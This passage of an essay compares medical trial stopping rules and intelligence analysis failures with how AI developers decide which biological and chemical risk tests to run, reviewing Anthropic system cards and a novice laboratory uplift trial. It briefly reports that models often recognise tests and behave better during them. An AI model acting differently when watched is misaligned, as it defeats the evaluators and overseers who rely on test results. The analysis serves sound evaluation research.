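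However, equipoise depends on what experts believe, and their beliefs may lag behind the evidence. Many doctors still doubted streptokinase in the mid-1980s, so the GISSI and ISIS-2 trials could satisfy the rule even though the pooled results already favoured the drug. Researchers who have not read the earlier trials can also be sincerely uncertain about a question those trials have answered.

Some funders and journals therefore require a systematic review before a new trial. In *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (2017), Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud go further and say that researchers should have to update the existing review before starting any new trial. *Accumulating Research*, a survey of cumulative meta-analyses, includes many cases where such a review would have reduced uncertainty, and some where researchers kept giving patients a placebo after pooled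 results could have shown that the treatment worked. A review may also show what the earlier trials failed to measure, which in the aprotinin case would have been at least as useful as counting the trials.

No ethics committee will stop evaluators from repeatedly giving a model the same quiz, because doing so doesn't deny anyone a treatment. But a team can require anyone proposing a test to first summarise what earlier tests of the same threat model found, including tests by other organisations.

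### How repeated pooling can mislead

Repeating a meta-analysis after every new trial raises the risk of a false positive, just as repeatedly analyzing the data from a single trial does. *Statistical methods for reliably updating meta-analyses* reports that the risk is substantial when a meta-analysis has few trials or their results differ a lot.

Trial sequential analysis deals with this by treating all the trials as one large unfinished trial. Researchers first work out how many patients they would need for a firm answer, called the required information size. For a comparison of death rates in two equal groups, the usual calculation for a single trial is:

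N = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average death rate across both groups and d is the difference that researchers want to detect. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 1.28 keeps the risk of missing a real effect at 10%. The number then has to go up if the trials disagree:

Required information size = N / (1 − D²)

Diversity (D²) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the trials' results differ beyond what chance would explain. Researchers then apply a stopping boundary, usually O'Brien-Fleming, based on the fraction of the required patients they have so far.

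Boesen and Gluud applied this to streptokinase. They assumed that 19% of patients would die without the drug and that it would prevent a fifth of those deaths, which makes p 17.1% and d 3.8 percentage points. A single trial would then need about 4,100 patients. The diversity was 52%, which raises the requirement to about 8,600.

The 2,432 patients in the trials up to 1973 were 28% of that number. At that point the boundary would be a z-score of about 4, but the interval that Lau and colleagues reported corresponds to about 2.7, so the benefit was not yet clear by this stricter standard. Boesen and Gluud found that the results crossed the boundary in 1985, when the ISAM trial was added.

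The date depends on the researchers' choices. With other plausible assumptions, the required information size ranged from 5,502 to 32,668 participants. In most versions of the analysis, the results crossed the boundary by the end of GISSI, which would make ISIS-2 unnecessary as a test of streptokinase. But when Boesen and Gluud included only trials that compared the drug with a placebo or no treatment, the z-score was 1.96 after GISSI and rose to 3.33 with ISIS-2. They had not registered their plan in advance, and they work at the unit that developed the method. The exact year is therefore not very reliable, although 1973 looks too early.

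Researchers can also stop too early. Wetterslev and colleagues describe four trials in which doctors cooled comatose patients who had survived cardiac arrest. Together the trials suggested a 17% lower risk of death, with a p-value of 0.05. International guidelines recommended cooling for ten years, during which nobody ran another trial comparing it with no cooling. But the four trials had fewer than half the patients needed for a firm answer. After correction for repeated looks at the data, the confidence interval ran from a 37% reduction in deaths to a 12% increase.

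A larger trial then compared cooling to 33°C with keeping patients at 36°C. Once researchers added its results, the pooled benefit was no longer significant, and a reduction as large as 17% looked unlikely. Both groups had their temperature controlled, so preventing fever might still help. But the guidelines had treated a borderline result from a few trials as a reason to stop testing.

### Why a statistical boundary cannot make the decision

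Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments, asked a panel of experts whether its reviewers should use such methods routinely. The panel advised against using them for main conclusions. Schmid and Chandler first drafted its statement under the title *Should Cochrane apply error-adjustment methods when conducting repeated meta-analyses?* The panel noted that a monitoring committee can stop a trial, but reviewers cannot control which trials other people run. Doctors, patients and health services also use the same review for different decisions, so one boundary cannot suit them all. The panel preferred formal decision analysis, which weighs a treatment's benefits, harms and costs, to declaring results statistically significant.

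This is consistent with Claxton's argument that significance alone should not decide which treatment to use. Trial sequential analysis is a useful warning against trusting a few small trials, but it cannot show whether another trial is worth its cost. A health service might reasonably adopt a cheap, safe treatment before the results cross the boundary, and might still pay for a trial comparing it with a rival afterwards.

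The panel did allow reviewers to stop updating the results for one outcome if the evidence of benefit is convincing or the treatment has serious adverse effects, provided that neither new data nor changes in medical practice are likely to alter the conclusion. AI evaluators will often find the last condition hard to meet. Streptokinase was much the same drug in 1988 as in 1973, so researchers could reasonably combine trials 15 years apart. But two uplift trials a year apart may test very different models, and the average of their results may not describe either model.

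## What intelligence services learned about collecting more

Intelligence services also have to decide how long to keep studying something that may change after they reach a conclusion. A foreign government can start, end or hide a weapons programme, and there are never enough satellites, agents and analysts to watch every government closely. The United States has a formal system for dividing up this effort. Official inquiries have examined why American and British services were so wrong about Iraq.

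### How collection is directed

Policymakers tell the agencies what they need to know, officials rank those needs, and managers assign satellites, agents and listening posts to the top ones. American agencies do this through the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which President George W. Bush ordered in February 2003. The NSA staff newsletter article *NIPF* (2003) describes the framework as a matrix that links issues to places or organisations, so one entry might be nuclear weapons in North Korea. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls it perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing American intelligence.

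The Director of National Intelligence signed the current rules, ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework* directive, in January 2021. Cabinet secretaries and agency heads submit their needs. A senior expert on each topic settles competing proposals and recommends priorities to the Director, who approves them. The President and the national security adviser set the top tier. Agencies label their collection requests with the framework's codes, so managers can check whether the work matched the priorities and adjust budgets. The Director reports to the President every year and can change a priority at any time if something urgent comes up. ExecutiveGov reported that President Biden also told National Security Council officials to update a separate list of presidential priorities at least every two years.

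Under the directive, agency heads base their recommendations on what policymakers need and on known gaps in information. They can also propose "areas for de-emphasis". If policymakers care equally about two targets, collectors should therefore move from the one analysts already understand to the other. This is close to assigning collectors by the value of information, since they go where somebody needs an answer and doesn't have it.

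However, the directive sets no level of knowledge at which collection should fall, so officials have to judge that themselves. They can also list only the gaps they know about. If everyone believes that a country has a weapons programme, officials will list its size, location and suppliers as gaps, but not whether it exists.

### The handicapper experiment

Analysts who have already reached a conclusion may still want more data, hoping to make it more accurate. Richards Heuer, who wrote for the CIA's analysts, questioned this hope using an experiment that psychologist Paul Slovic described in a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*.

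Slovic recruited eight expert handicappers, people who predict the results of horse races. Each chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts they would most like to have from a list of 88 about a horse and its past races, such as the weight it would carry. They then received data from 40 real races, with nothing to identify the horses. For each race, they ranked the five horses they expected to finish highest and stated how confident they were, first with 5 facts per horse, then with 10, 20 and 40.

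Collins reports in *Additional information* that handicappers given five items of information picked the winner 17% of the time. Each race had ten horses, so guessing would have been right 10% of the time. The handicappers thought they were right 19% of the time, which was very close to their actual accuracy. Their accuracy was still 17% with ten items and with 40, but their confidence rose to 24% and then to above 30%. With more information, three handicappers got worse, two improved and three stayed about the same.

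Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020) reproduces part of Slovic's talk, including the further finding that when the handicappers judged the same race twice, their rankings changed more if they had more information.

The flat accuracy is less surprising given that the handicappers started with the five items they considered most useful. With only 320 predictions at each level of information, the experiment could also easily have missed an improvement of two or three percentage points. The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss, because it was much larger and every handicapper showed it.

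Other research mostly supports the finding about confidence. In an earlier experiment, 32 psychologists read a patient's case history in four parts and answered the same 25 questions after each part. Their confidence rose sharply, but their accuracy hardly changed. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reported three studies in which confidence increased more than accuracy. A possible explanation is the title of a 2018 paper by Klein and O'Brien, *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*. Another team replicated one of its experiments in 2024. More information can even hurt performance. In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), basketball fans who bet real money earned less if they knew the names of the teams, although they believed the names helped.

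But extra information can improve judgment. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, people who gathered more information before making an estimate did better. In a 1986 experiment, people who gave ranges for unknown quantities became less overconfident as they learned more, because their predictions improved and they gave wider ranges. Confidence will probably grow faster than accuracy as people learn more, but whether accuracy grows at all depends on what the new information is about.

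### Refining an estimate and testing its assumptions

Heuer's explanation was that experts rely on a few important facts and on a mental model, their assumptions about which facts matter and how they are related. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), he argued that new information improves a judgement if it corrects one of those facts or changes the mental model. More detail about facts the analyst has already considered, or extra facts that barely influence the outcome, do little for accuracy. Yet Heuer thought that most of what analysts receive is one of these less useful kinds. It makes them more confident because so much material seems to support their conclusion.

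Different problems call for different kinds of information. An analyst assessing whether an army division is ready to fight can follow established rules, so better data on its soldiers and equipment will improve the answer. There are no such rules for predicting what a foreign leader will do. That prediction depends mostly on the analyst's assumptions, and more data will not correct them unless someone collects it for that purpose.

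People rarely look for evidence against their own assumptions. Heuer described an experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason asked people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. They could propose other sequences and were told whether each one fitted. Someone who suspected that the rule was "ascending even numbers" might try 8, 10, 14, which fitted that rule but also many others, including the correct one, any three ascending numbers. Trying 3, 5, 7 would have shown that the numbers did not have to be even. Only 6 of 29 people were right the first time they thought they had the answer.

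The result for 8, 10, 14 was equally likely under both rules, which in the terms used for AI tests is a likelihood ratio of 1. An evaluation team does something similar when it gives each new model another virology quiz to support its view that AI helps people make biological weapons. The quiz refines the estimate of what the model knows, but it takes a laboratory trial to test the assumption that lack of knowledge holds attackers back.

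### Iraq's weapons programmes

The most damaging untested assumption was probably the belief that Iraq still had chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes in 2003. An American presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb traced the history of that belief in the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report, *Case Study*.

In November 1990, American analysts had found no coordinated nuclear programme in Iraq and thought Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered a large programme that had come much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. Iraq also hid documents and equipment from international inspectors. Analysts therefore had good reason to distrust the Iraqi government and to fear underestimating it again.

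However, the programme had essentially ended in 1991. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no sign that Iraq had tried to restart it. The group also found no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones.

For most of the 1990s, analysts were fairly careful about what they did not know. In 1997 the agencies' joint nuclear committee acknowledged that it had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Inspections stopped in 1998 after Saddam Hussein obstructed them, and the next year the committee noted that Iraq had more opportunity for secret work without them. At the end of 2000, the agencies still saw no major steps towards a bomb. Yet by October 2002 most agencies had concluded, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

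The main reason for the change was a shipment of high-strength aluminium tubes. In 2001 the CIA decided that Iraq probably wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for rockets. The tubes matched the dimensions and material of those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the new tubes were also for rockets, the CIA called this a probable cover story.

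The commission accepted that it had been reasonable to suspect Iraq. It criticized analysts for letting the suspicion harden until they required proof that Iraq did not have the weapons, and treated missing evidence as a sign of successful hiding. Treating missing evidence this way was a mistake, because if finding weapons would have made analysts more confident, finding none should have made them at least slightly less confident.

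Suppose analysts put the chance that a programme existed at 90% and thought a search would miss a hidden programme 80% of the time. One fruitless search should lower their estimate only to 88%, so they would be right to give it little weight. But ten independent fruitless searches should lower it to 49%. If the same method of hiding could defeat every search, the estimate should fall less, and the analysts would need a different kind of search.

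### How more collection made the error worse

In 2000 an internal study recommended that the agencies point satellites at suspected weapons sites, and between 2001 and 2002 they more than doubled the imagery they collected on Iraq's weapons programmes. Nobody properly explained this to the analysts. They saw more activity in the pictures and concluded that Iraq was doing more, but much of the increase may have come from taking more pictures. They judged that Iraq had added much of its supposed stockpile of 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons in the previous year, partly because they saw trucks at ammunition depots. Those trucks were probably doing routine maintenance and supply work.

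An AI evaluation team can make the same mistake. If it runs twice as many tests and finds twice as many dangerous answers, the model may not have changed.

Analysts also counted some evidence more than once. Nearly all the information on mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts thought they had more independent confirmation than they did because reports sometimes described the same source in different ways, according to a review by former senior intelligence officers (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005, *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*).

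They found that the agencies relied heavily on information from before late 1998, and that nobody had directed collection at finding out whether the programmes still existed. In 2002 the CIA director's centre for weapons intelligence published a detailed list of what analysts still needed to know. The centre assumed that the programmes were active and asked for more detail. The many gaps did not lead anyone to doubt that the programmes were active.

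Intelligence agencies could have given Iraq more attention. North Korea's and Iran's weapons programmes ranked higher until late 2002, and technical collection in Iraq concentrated on air defences that threatened American aircraft. More resources might have helped, but probably only if the agencies had used them to test their assumption that Iraq had illicit weapons programmes. From June 2000 to January 2003, one branch of technical intelligence produced more than 1,000 reports on Iraq's weapons, and none gave a definitive sign of weapons activity. Direct access was more useful. After inspectors returned in autumn 2002, the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iraq's aluminium tubes were probably for rockets.

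In Britain, Prime Minister Tony Blair appointed a committee under Lord Butler to compare the intelligence with what was found after the invasion. In July 2004 it reported "serious flaws" in British intelligence, as Stinson (2004) noted in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The committee found that analysts in some areas had given too little thought to other explanations, applied a different burden of proof to Iraq's declarations, and leaned towards the worst case.

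Both services faced a difficult target. Few Iraqis knew that Saddam had destroyed his stocks, and Kerr and colleagues point out that a secretive government cannot convincingly prove that it has no weapons. The analysts probably could not have reached certainty, but they could have told policymakers that their direct evidence was old and their recent evidence weak.

### How findings expire

The 1991 discovery was correct, but the programme it described was about to end. This is an example of drift, a change in the thing measured after the measurement. A finding that a country has no programme can also become outdated if the country starts one.

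A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Let a be the chance each year that an active programme ends, and b the chance that an inactive one starts. If p₀ is the probability of an active programme at the last reliable look, the probability t years later is:

p(t) = p\* + (p₀ − p\*)(1 − a − b)ᵗ, where p\* = b / (a + b)

For illustration, suppose a is 10% and b is 5%, and nobody learns anything new:

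| Years since the last reliable look | Chance of a programme if there was one | Chance of a programme if there was none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 68% | 16% |
| 11 | 44% | 28% |

Both columns move towards p\*, which is 33% here. Eventually the old finding has almost no influence on the estimate, whether it was alarming or reassuring. The developer in the worked example installs safeguards when the risk exceeds 10%. With these figures, it would still keep them after 11 years if the old finding was alarming, and would need to add them within four years if it was reassuring. An old finding of danger can therefore still justify a modest precaution when it is much too weak to justify a war.

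### Watching a short list of indicators

Repeating a deep study every year in case something had changed would be too expensive, so intelligence services use warning intelligence. After analysts have studied a target, they list a few observable signs that would probably appear before an attack or some other major change. For an army, these might include calling up reservists, moving ammunition forward and cancelling leave. A small staff can watch for the signs at low cost and bring back the specialists if enough of them appear. The American system has its own directive, dated 2006 and listed by the Federation of American Scientists.

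Many indicators also appear when no attack is coming, so the best ones are those that are rare when nothing is wrong. Heuer noted that military movements before an attack often look the same as a bluff meant to put pressure on another government. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any month that an enemy is about to attack, and that troops gather at the border before 90% of attacks but also in 15% of ordinary months. Seeing them gather raises the chance of an attack only to 11%. Suppose also that allied advisers' families suddenly leave the country before half of all attacks, but in only 1% of ordinary months. If the two signs are independent, seeing both raises the chance to 86%.

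In October 1973, Israeli military intelligence saw both kinds of sign but did not expect a war. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. They had good evidence for this belief, which was probably true until late 1972, when Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided to fight a limited war without those aircraft.

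In the autumn of 1973, Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal, and Israeli analysts took this for an annual exercise. Israel had gone on alert that spring after earlier signs of war, and no attack had come, which made the new signs easier to discount. On 4 and 5 October, the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Analysts considered other explanations, such as a quarrel between Moscow and its allies. On 5 October they described the Egyptian preparations in detail but still judged war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked the next afternoon, when Israel had only just begun to call up most of its reserves.

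The indicators had appeared, but the people interpreting them still believed the conclusion the indicators were supposed to test. After the war, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against its prevailing assessments. The Silberman-Robb commission later recommended that American agencies create groups "licensed to be troublesome", though it thought they would solve only part of the problem.

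Services can also decide in advance what they will do when an indicator appears. Calling up an army at every alarm would be too expensive, and people would stop responding after a few false alarms. Reviewing the evidence again costs much less, so services can do it even when the sign is weak. The same principle applies to the triggers for retesting an AI model.

### Where the comparison with AI testing fails

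Most AI capability tests are easier than collecting intelligence on a hostile state. Evaluators can usually rerun the same model under the same conditions with one thing changed. They can also check their methods on a model known to have the ability. American analysts could not rerun 1998 with the inspectors still in Iraq, and they had no comparable country with a known weapons programme on which to test their satellites. An evaluation team with access to a model therefore has much less excuse for relying on an old result when a new one could change a decision.

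But outside evaluators may lose that access if a developer stops sharing its models or withdraws an old version. They are then in a similar position to the analysts after 1998 and should state how old their direct evidence is.

Iraq's government also knew that foreign services were watching and tried to mislead them. A model that lacks a skill is not hiding anything, but METR found that models often recognise tests and behave better during them, which makes alignment testing more like intelligence work. Evaluators then face the problem that the CIA had with the tubes, because no test can change their minds if they treat bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof of deception.

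The people in a threat model are harder to test than the AI system, because they hide and nobody can rerun their decisions. An evaluator can measure whether the system would help someone make a weapon, but not whether anyone is trying to make one. For that, evaluators depend on police and intelligence services, whose reports may be old, secret or wrong.

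## How AI developers scaled back tests for biological and chemical risk

Since 2025 the leading AI developers have installed safeguards against biological and chemical weapons without first proving that their models needed them. Anthropic's system cards, the test reports it publishes with each model, show how this changed its testing. In May 2025 the company was still testing whether a model could help a novice make a known weapon. By summer 2026 it assumed that each new model could, and it was using its most expensive tests to study a different question.

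### Safeguards before proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its earlier models had only ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and guarding their weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 added classifiers, which are programs that check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under ASL-3, Anthropic also paid outsiders who found ways around the classifiers and added more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights.

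Anthropic acknowledged at the time that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections, though it had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. The tests on Opus 4 included uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons, attack exercises by experts and written virology tests. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require ASL-3.

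Anthropic's policy required the stronger protections for any model that had reached the threshold or that staff had not yet shown to be far enough below it. An inconclusive test result therefore led to the same protections as an alarming one.

Anthropic expected the ASL-3 classifiers to need a moderate amount of extra computing power and to block some legitimate questions. Thin evidence is enough to justify a safeguard with such fairly minor drawbacks when the possible loss is very large, so adopting ASL-3 was reasonable.

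Anthropic still planned to keep testing Opus 4, and wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. But it also wanted to develop and refine the protections before a later model needed them, and no test of Opus 4 could change that reason. Even if tests had clearly shown that Opus 4 was safe, the company might have been able to remove the protections for only a few months, until a stronger model arrived.

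By 2026 Anthropic was using a threshold called CB-1. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having passed because it was broadly more capable than models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the company had "conservatively" treated the same way.

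The assumption passes from one model to the next. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, also treats CB-1 as automatic once a model is at least as dangerous as its predecessor, though it notes that some of the biology reviewers did not rate the newer model higher. This inference is sensible for knowledge of known weapons, because models rarely lose much of their predecessors' knowledge. But if Anthropic was too cautious about the first model, it will be too cautious about all the later ones. American analysts made a similar but worse mistake when they came to treat a reasonable suspicion about Iraq as a conclusion. The word "conservatively" helps prevent that mistake by showing readers that CB-1 began as a precaution rather than a finding.

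### What Anthropic left out for Claude Opus 5

The Opus 5 card contains two rules about doing less. First, Anthropic may omit expensive work such as uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment. This is close to the principle that a test has no value if the same action is best whatever the result. Second, when the safeguards for a threshold are already in place, locating the threshold precisely is "less consequential", so Anthropic may discuss it in less detail. Read literally, the second rule covers only what Anthropic publishes, but it rests on the same reasoning.

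For Opus 5, Anthropic ran no expert red teaming, no uplift trials and no other resource-intensive tests with human participants. It ran five automated evaluations on several versions of the model, including one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and reported the highest score on each. Three of the five concerned known biological weapons:

| Test | Level that Anthropic considers notable | Opus 5 |
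|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the expert average | 0.59 |
| Evading DNA suppliers' checks | all 10 pathogens | 7 of 10 |

Opus 5 scored more than two and a half times the expert average on the virology questions. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest model at the time, had already exceeded that average, with scores of 0.47 and 0.56. The test had therefore stopped being informative for decisions based on the expert average before Opus 5 took it.

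The omissions were justified as far as CB-1 is concerned, because an uplift trial would not have changed the safeguards. They were already in place, and Anthropic would have had reason to keep them even if the model had done poorly in the trial, since several other scores were higher, a more capable successor was on the way and the safeguards already ran on other products. For the same reasons, the three automated tests could not change the CB-1 safeguards either, but they take little effort to run and could reveal an unexpected jump in capability between models.

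Anthropic gave chemical weapons less attention than biological ones. All five automated evaluations were biological, and the company did no dedicated chemical red teaming. It relied on monitoring and on classifiers that block high-priority chemical weapons content. Those safeguards may be enough, but the CB-1 assumption for chemistry depended almost entirely on what the company believed about earlier models. Evidence that a model knows virology is a poor guide to what it knows about chemistry, so at least an occasional chemistry test seems worthwhile.

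### Written tests and laboratory work

A high score on a virology test shows that a model can answer difficult questions, but making a biological weapon also takes practical work. The research group Epoch AI argued in 2025 that developers' published tests left out so much of this work that they were weak evidence that an amateur could make such a weapon.

The organisation Active Site tested the practical part directly in the 153-participant laboratory trial mentioned earlier, and published the results in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, researchers randomly assigned novices to use either AI models from that period or only the internet. The participants then attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant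 was in.

On the main measure, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core of the process, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, or about four people against five. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The researchers also pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

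The main result is very imprecise because so few people finished. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two completion rates. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than a third of the time. The researchers would have needed about 860 participants to detect a doubling 90% of the time. The results do make a fivefold increase very unlikely for the models and tasks tested.

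The laboratory trial gives little support for using written tests to predict what novices can do in practice. Models available in mid-2025 already scored above the expert average on the virology questions, and in the written study described by CSIS, novices using AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol. Yet novices in the laboratory had about the same completion rate with and without AI. Written tests measure knowledge, and the novices in the laboratory apparently failed mostly for other reasons, such as technique. Using a score of 0.59 to estimate how many more people could make a weapon would therefore be a mistake.

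However, the trial is no reason to remove cheap safeguards. It covered models a year older than Opus 5, and one group of novices over one summer. An attacker might have more time, more training or several colleagues. The trial is more useful for expensive decisions, such as how much a government should spend on defences against an attack, because those depend on the size of the risk.

A more convincing result would need a larger trial with current models, but those models would be old by the time the result was published. Active Site published its results about six months after the last participants finished. Such a delay is a serious problem if uplift trials are used to decide about any one release, but less so if they are used to check whether cheap written tests predict anything.

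In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic announced that future cards would drop a written test on evading DNA suppliers' checks, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The automatic grading may reject some designs that would work and accept some that would not, so Anthropic doubts that a higher score means a greater chance of real-world success. The results also look erratic. Opus 5 succeeded for seven of the ten pathogens, while Mythos 5.1, a generally stronger model, met all the criteria for only one, though the two models' system cards describe success slightly differently.

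Anthropic stopped this test because the evidence it produced was poor. A different score would not have changed the safeguards, partly because Anthropic did not trust the score. It is still unknown whether a model can help a buyer get around a control that many countries depend on, so a better test could be useful to DNA suppliers and lawmakers even if Anthropic had no use for it.

The virology questions had a smaller problem, which is that they can no longer rank Anthropic's newest models. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the questions, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. These changes are about as large as the differences between the newest models. Anthropic did not consider the changes meaningful for CB-1, and all of the newest models still score far above the experts.

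### Where the case for omitting tests was weaker

A model reaches Anthropic's other threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical or biological weapons. A well-funded team with such a model could design and use a novel weapon without recruiting any of the world's few leading specialists.

Anthropic has not concluded that any of its models crosses this threshold, but the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described the judgement as much less clear than for earlier models. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for the general public, and Mythos is for vetted users who need help with biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Fable 5 wider restrictions, which also cover biological research with both peaceful and harmful uses.

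Anthropic released Opus 5 a month later with only the narrower ASL-3 protections that Opus 4.8 had. To justify this and the lack of human studies, the company had to show that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5, but its automated tests did not show that. Two of them, developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, used unpublished data, so the answers could not have been in the models' training data. In one, a model is given measurements of RNA sequences, predicts how other sequences will perform and designs new ones. Opus 5 scored above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants on both parts of the task and did about as well as Mythos 5. In the other, Opus 5 predicted which altered versions of a harmless virus shell would assemble correctly, and it matched or beat Mythos 5 under every condition.

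Anthropic therefore relied on other evidence. Staff had seen Opus 5 get stuck checking its own work. They also described a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, at different settings. In one attempt, it gave up on part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced no designs and stopped producing any output for the last eight hours.

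This realistic task revealed a weakness that the shorter tests had missed. But it was run only three times, with one success for Mythos 5 and two failures for Opus 5. If the two models were equally likely to succeed, the chance of this result could still be as high as 15%. The Opus 5 runs also used an early version of the model, not the one Anthropic released.

If human experts had found in July that Opus 5 was about as useful as Mythos 5, Anthropic would probably have changed the safeguards on Opus 5. It would have had the same reason to restrict that model as it later had for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September and which differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 again found that the model fell short of CB-2, but the company gave it the wider biological safeguards of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

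The ranking also affected what people could get from Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published in August, Fable 5 passes requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. The public therefore received whatever help Opus 5 and its narrower filters allowed. If Opus 5 was as capable as Mythos 5 in biology, the extra restrictions lost much of their benefit.

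The rule for omitting expensive tests is sound, but it requires knowing that a model does not advance the frontier, which has to be measured. Anthropic needed to know where Opus 5 ranked for CB-2, though not for CB-1. Even a short exercise with a few biologists who had already used Mythos 5 would have been worth considering for CB-2.

### Human studies for Mythos 5.1

Anthropic did run human studies for Mythos 5.1. It explained that automated tests were necessary but not sufficient for models of this class. The tests are short and carefully set up to bring out particular skills, so they can miss general improvements that make a researcher more productive, as well as the difficulties of using a model in real research. Opus 5's failure in the protein experiment is an example of those difficulties.

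Most of the new work concerned CB-2. For CB-1, Anthropic reran the three existing automated tests. For CB-2, it repeated the two Dyno tests and had experts try to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help. The experts rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights of the kind only a world-leading expert could give). No expert gave the model a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2, for saving experts meaningful time. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

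In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models for 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

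Some of this evidence points towards CB-2. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. But a plant pathologist with a doctorate is not one of the world's few leading specialists, and the specialists in the exercise still caught technical problems that the model missed.

Anthropic based its decision mainly on the mistakes Mythos 5.1 made. The model rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design however people prompted it. Its plans were optimistic, and it changed them only when someone challenged it. Some of the quantities it gave were guesses, and it occasionally misrepresented published findings. People who already knew the subject could catch such errors, but others carried them forward. The model was therefore a poor replacement for an expert, since people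 still needed expertise to use it safely.

Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 had probably not reached CB-2, but they objected to relying so heavily on so few people. Only three chemists gave ratings, which ranged from 0 to the level of a knowledgeable specialist. Replacing one of the three with another chemist could have made the model look much stronger.

The reviewers also suspected that one of the automated tests underestimated the model. In the RNA task, the human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours and a million tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 for a million output tokens from the successor model, much less than a specialist would earn in that time. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two million tokens, 24 hours and reports on earlier attempts, its results improved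 on every measure. The reports may explain much of the improvement, but it is still a good reason to rerun the test with more tokens and time.

Their third concern was independent review. METR tested Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, but Anthropic described no comparable outside review of its conclusion on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio had reviewed one of the company's earlier risk reports, and the reviewers wanted such reviews for every major release. Outside review matters more when the evidence consists of expert judgement, which outsiders cannot check by rerunning a test.

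The card shows two other weaknesses. First, the exercises had no group working without the model, so they could not measure uplift. Participants' belief that they needed the model is weak evidence, since people often misjudge how much extra information helps them. Second, most participants used an early version without safety training, which sometimes refused or underperformed on biology tasks. Anthropic suspected that using this version also made the model's scientific mistakes somewhat worse, which modestly lowered Anthropic's confidence in the conclusion.

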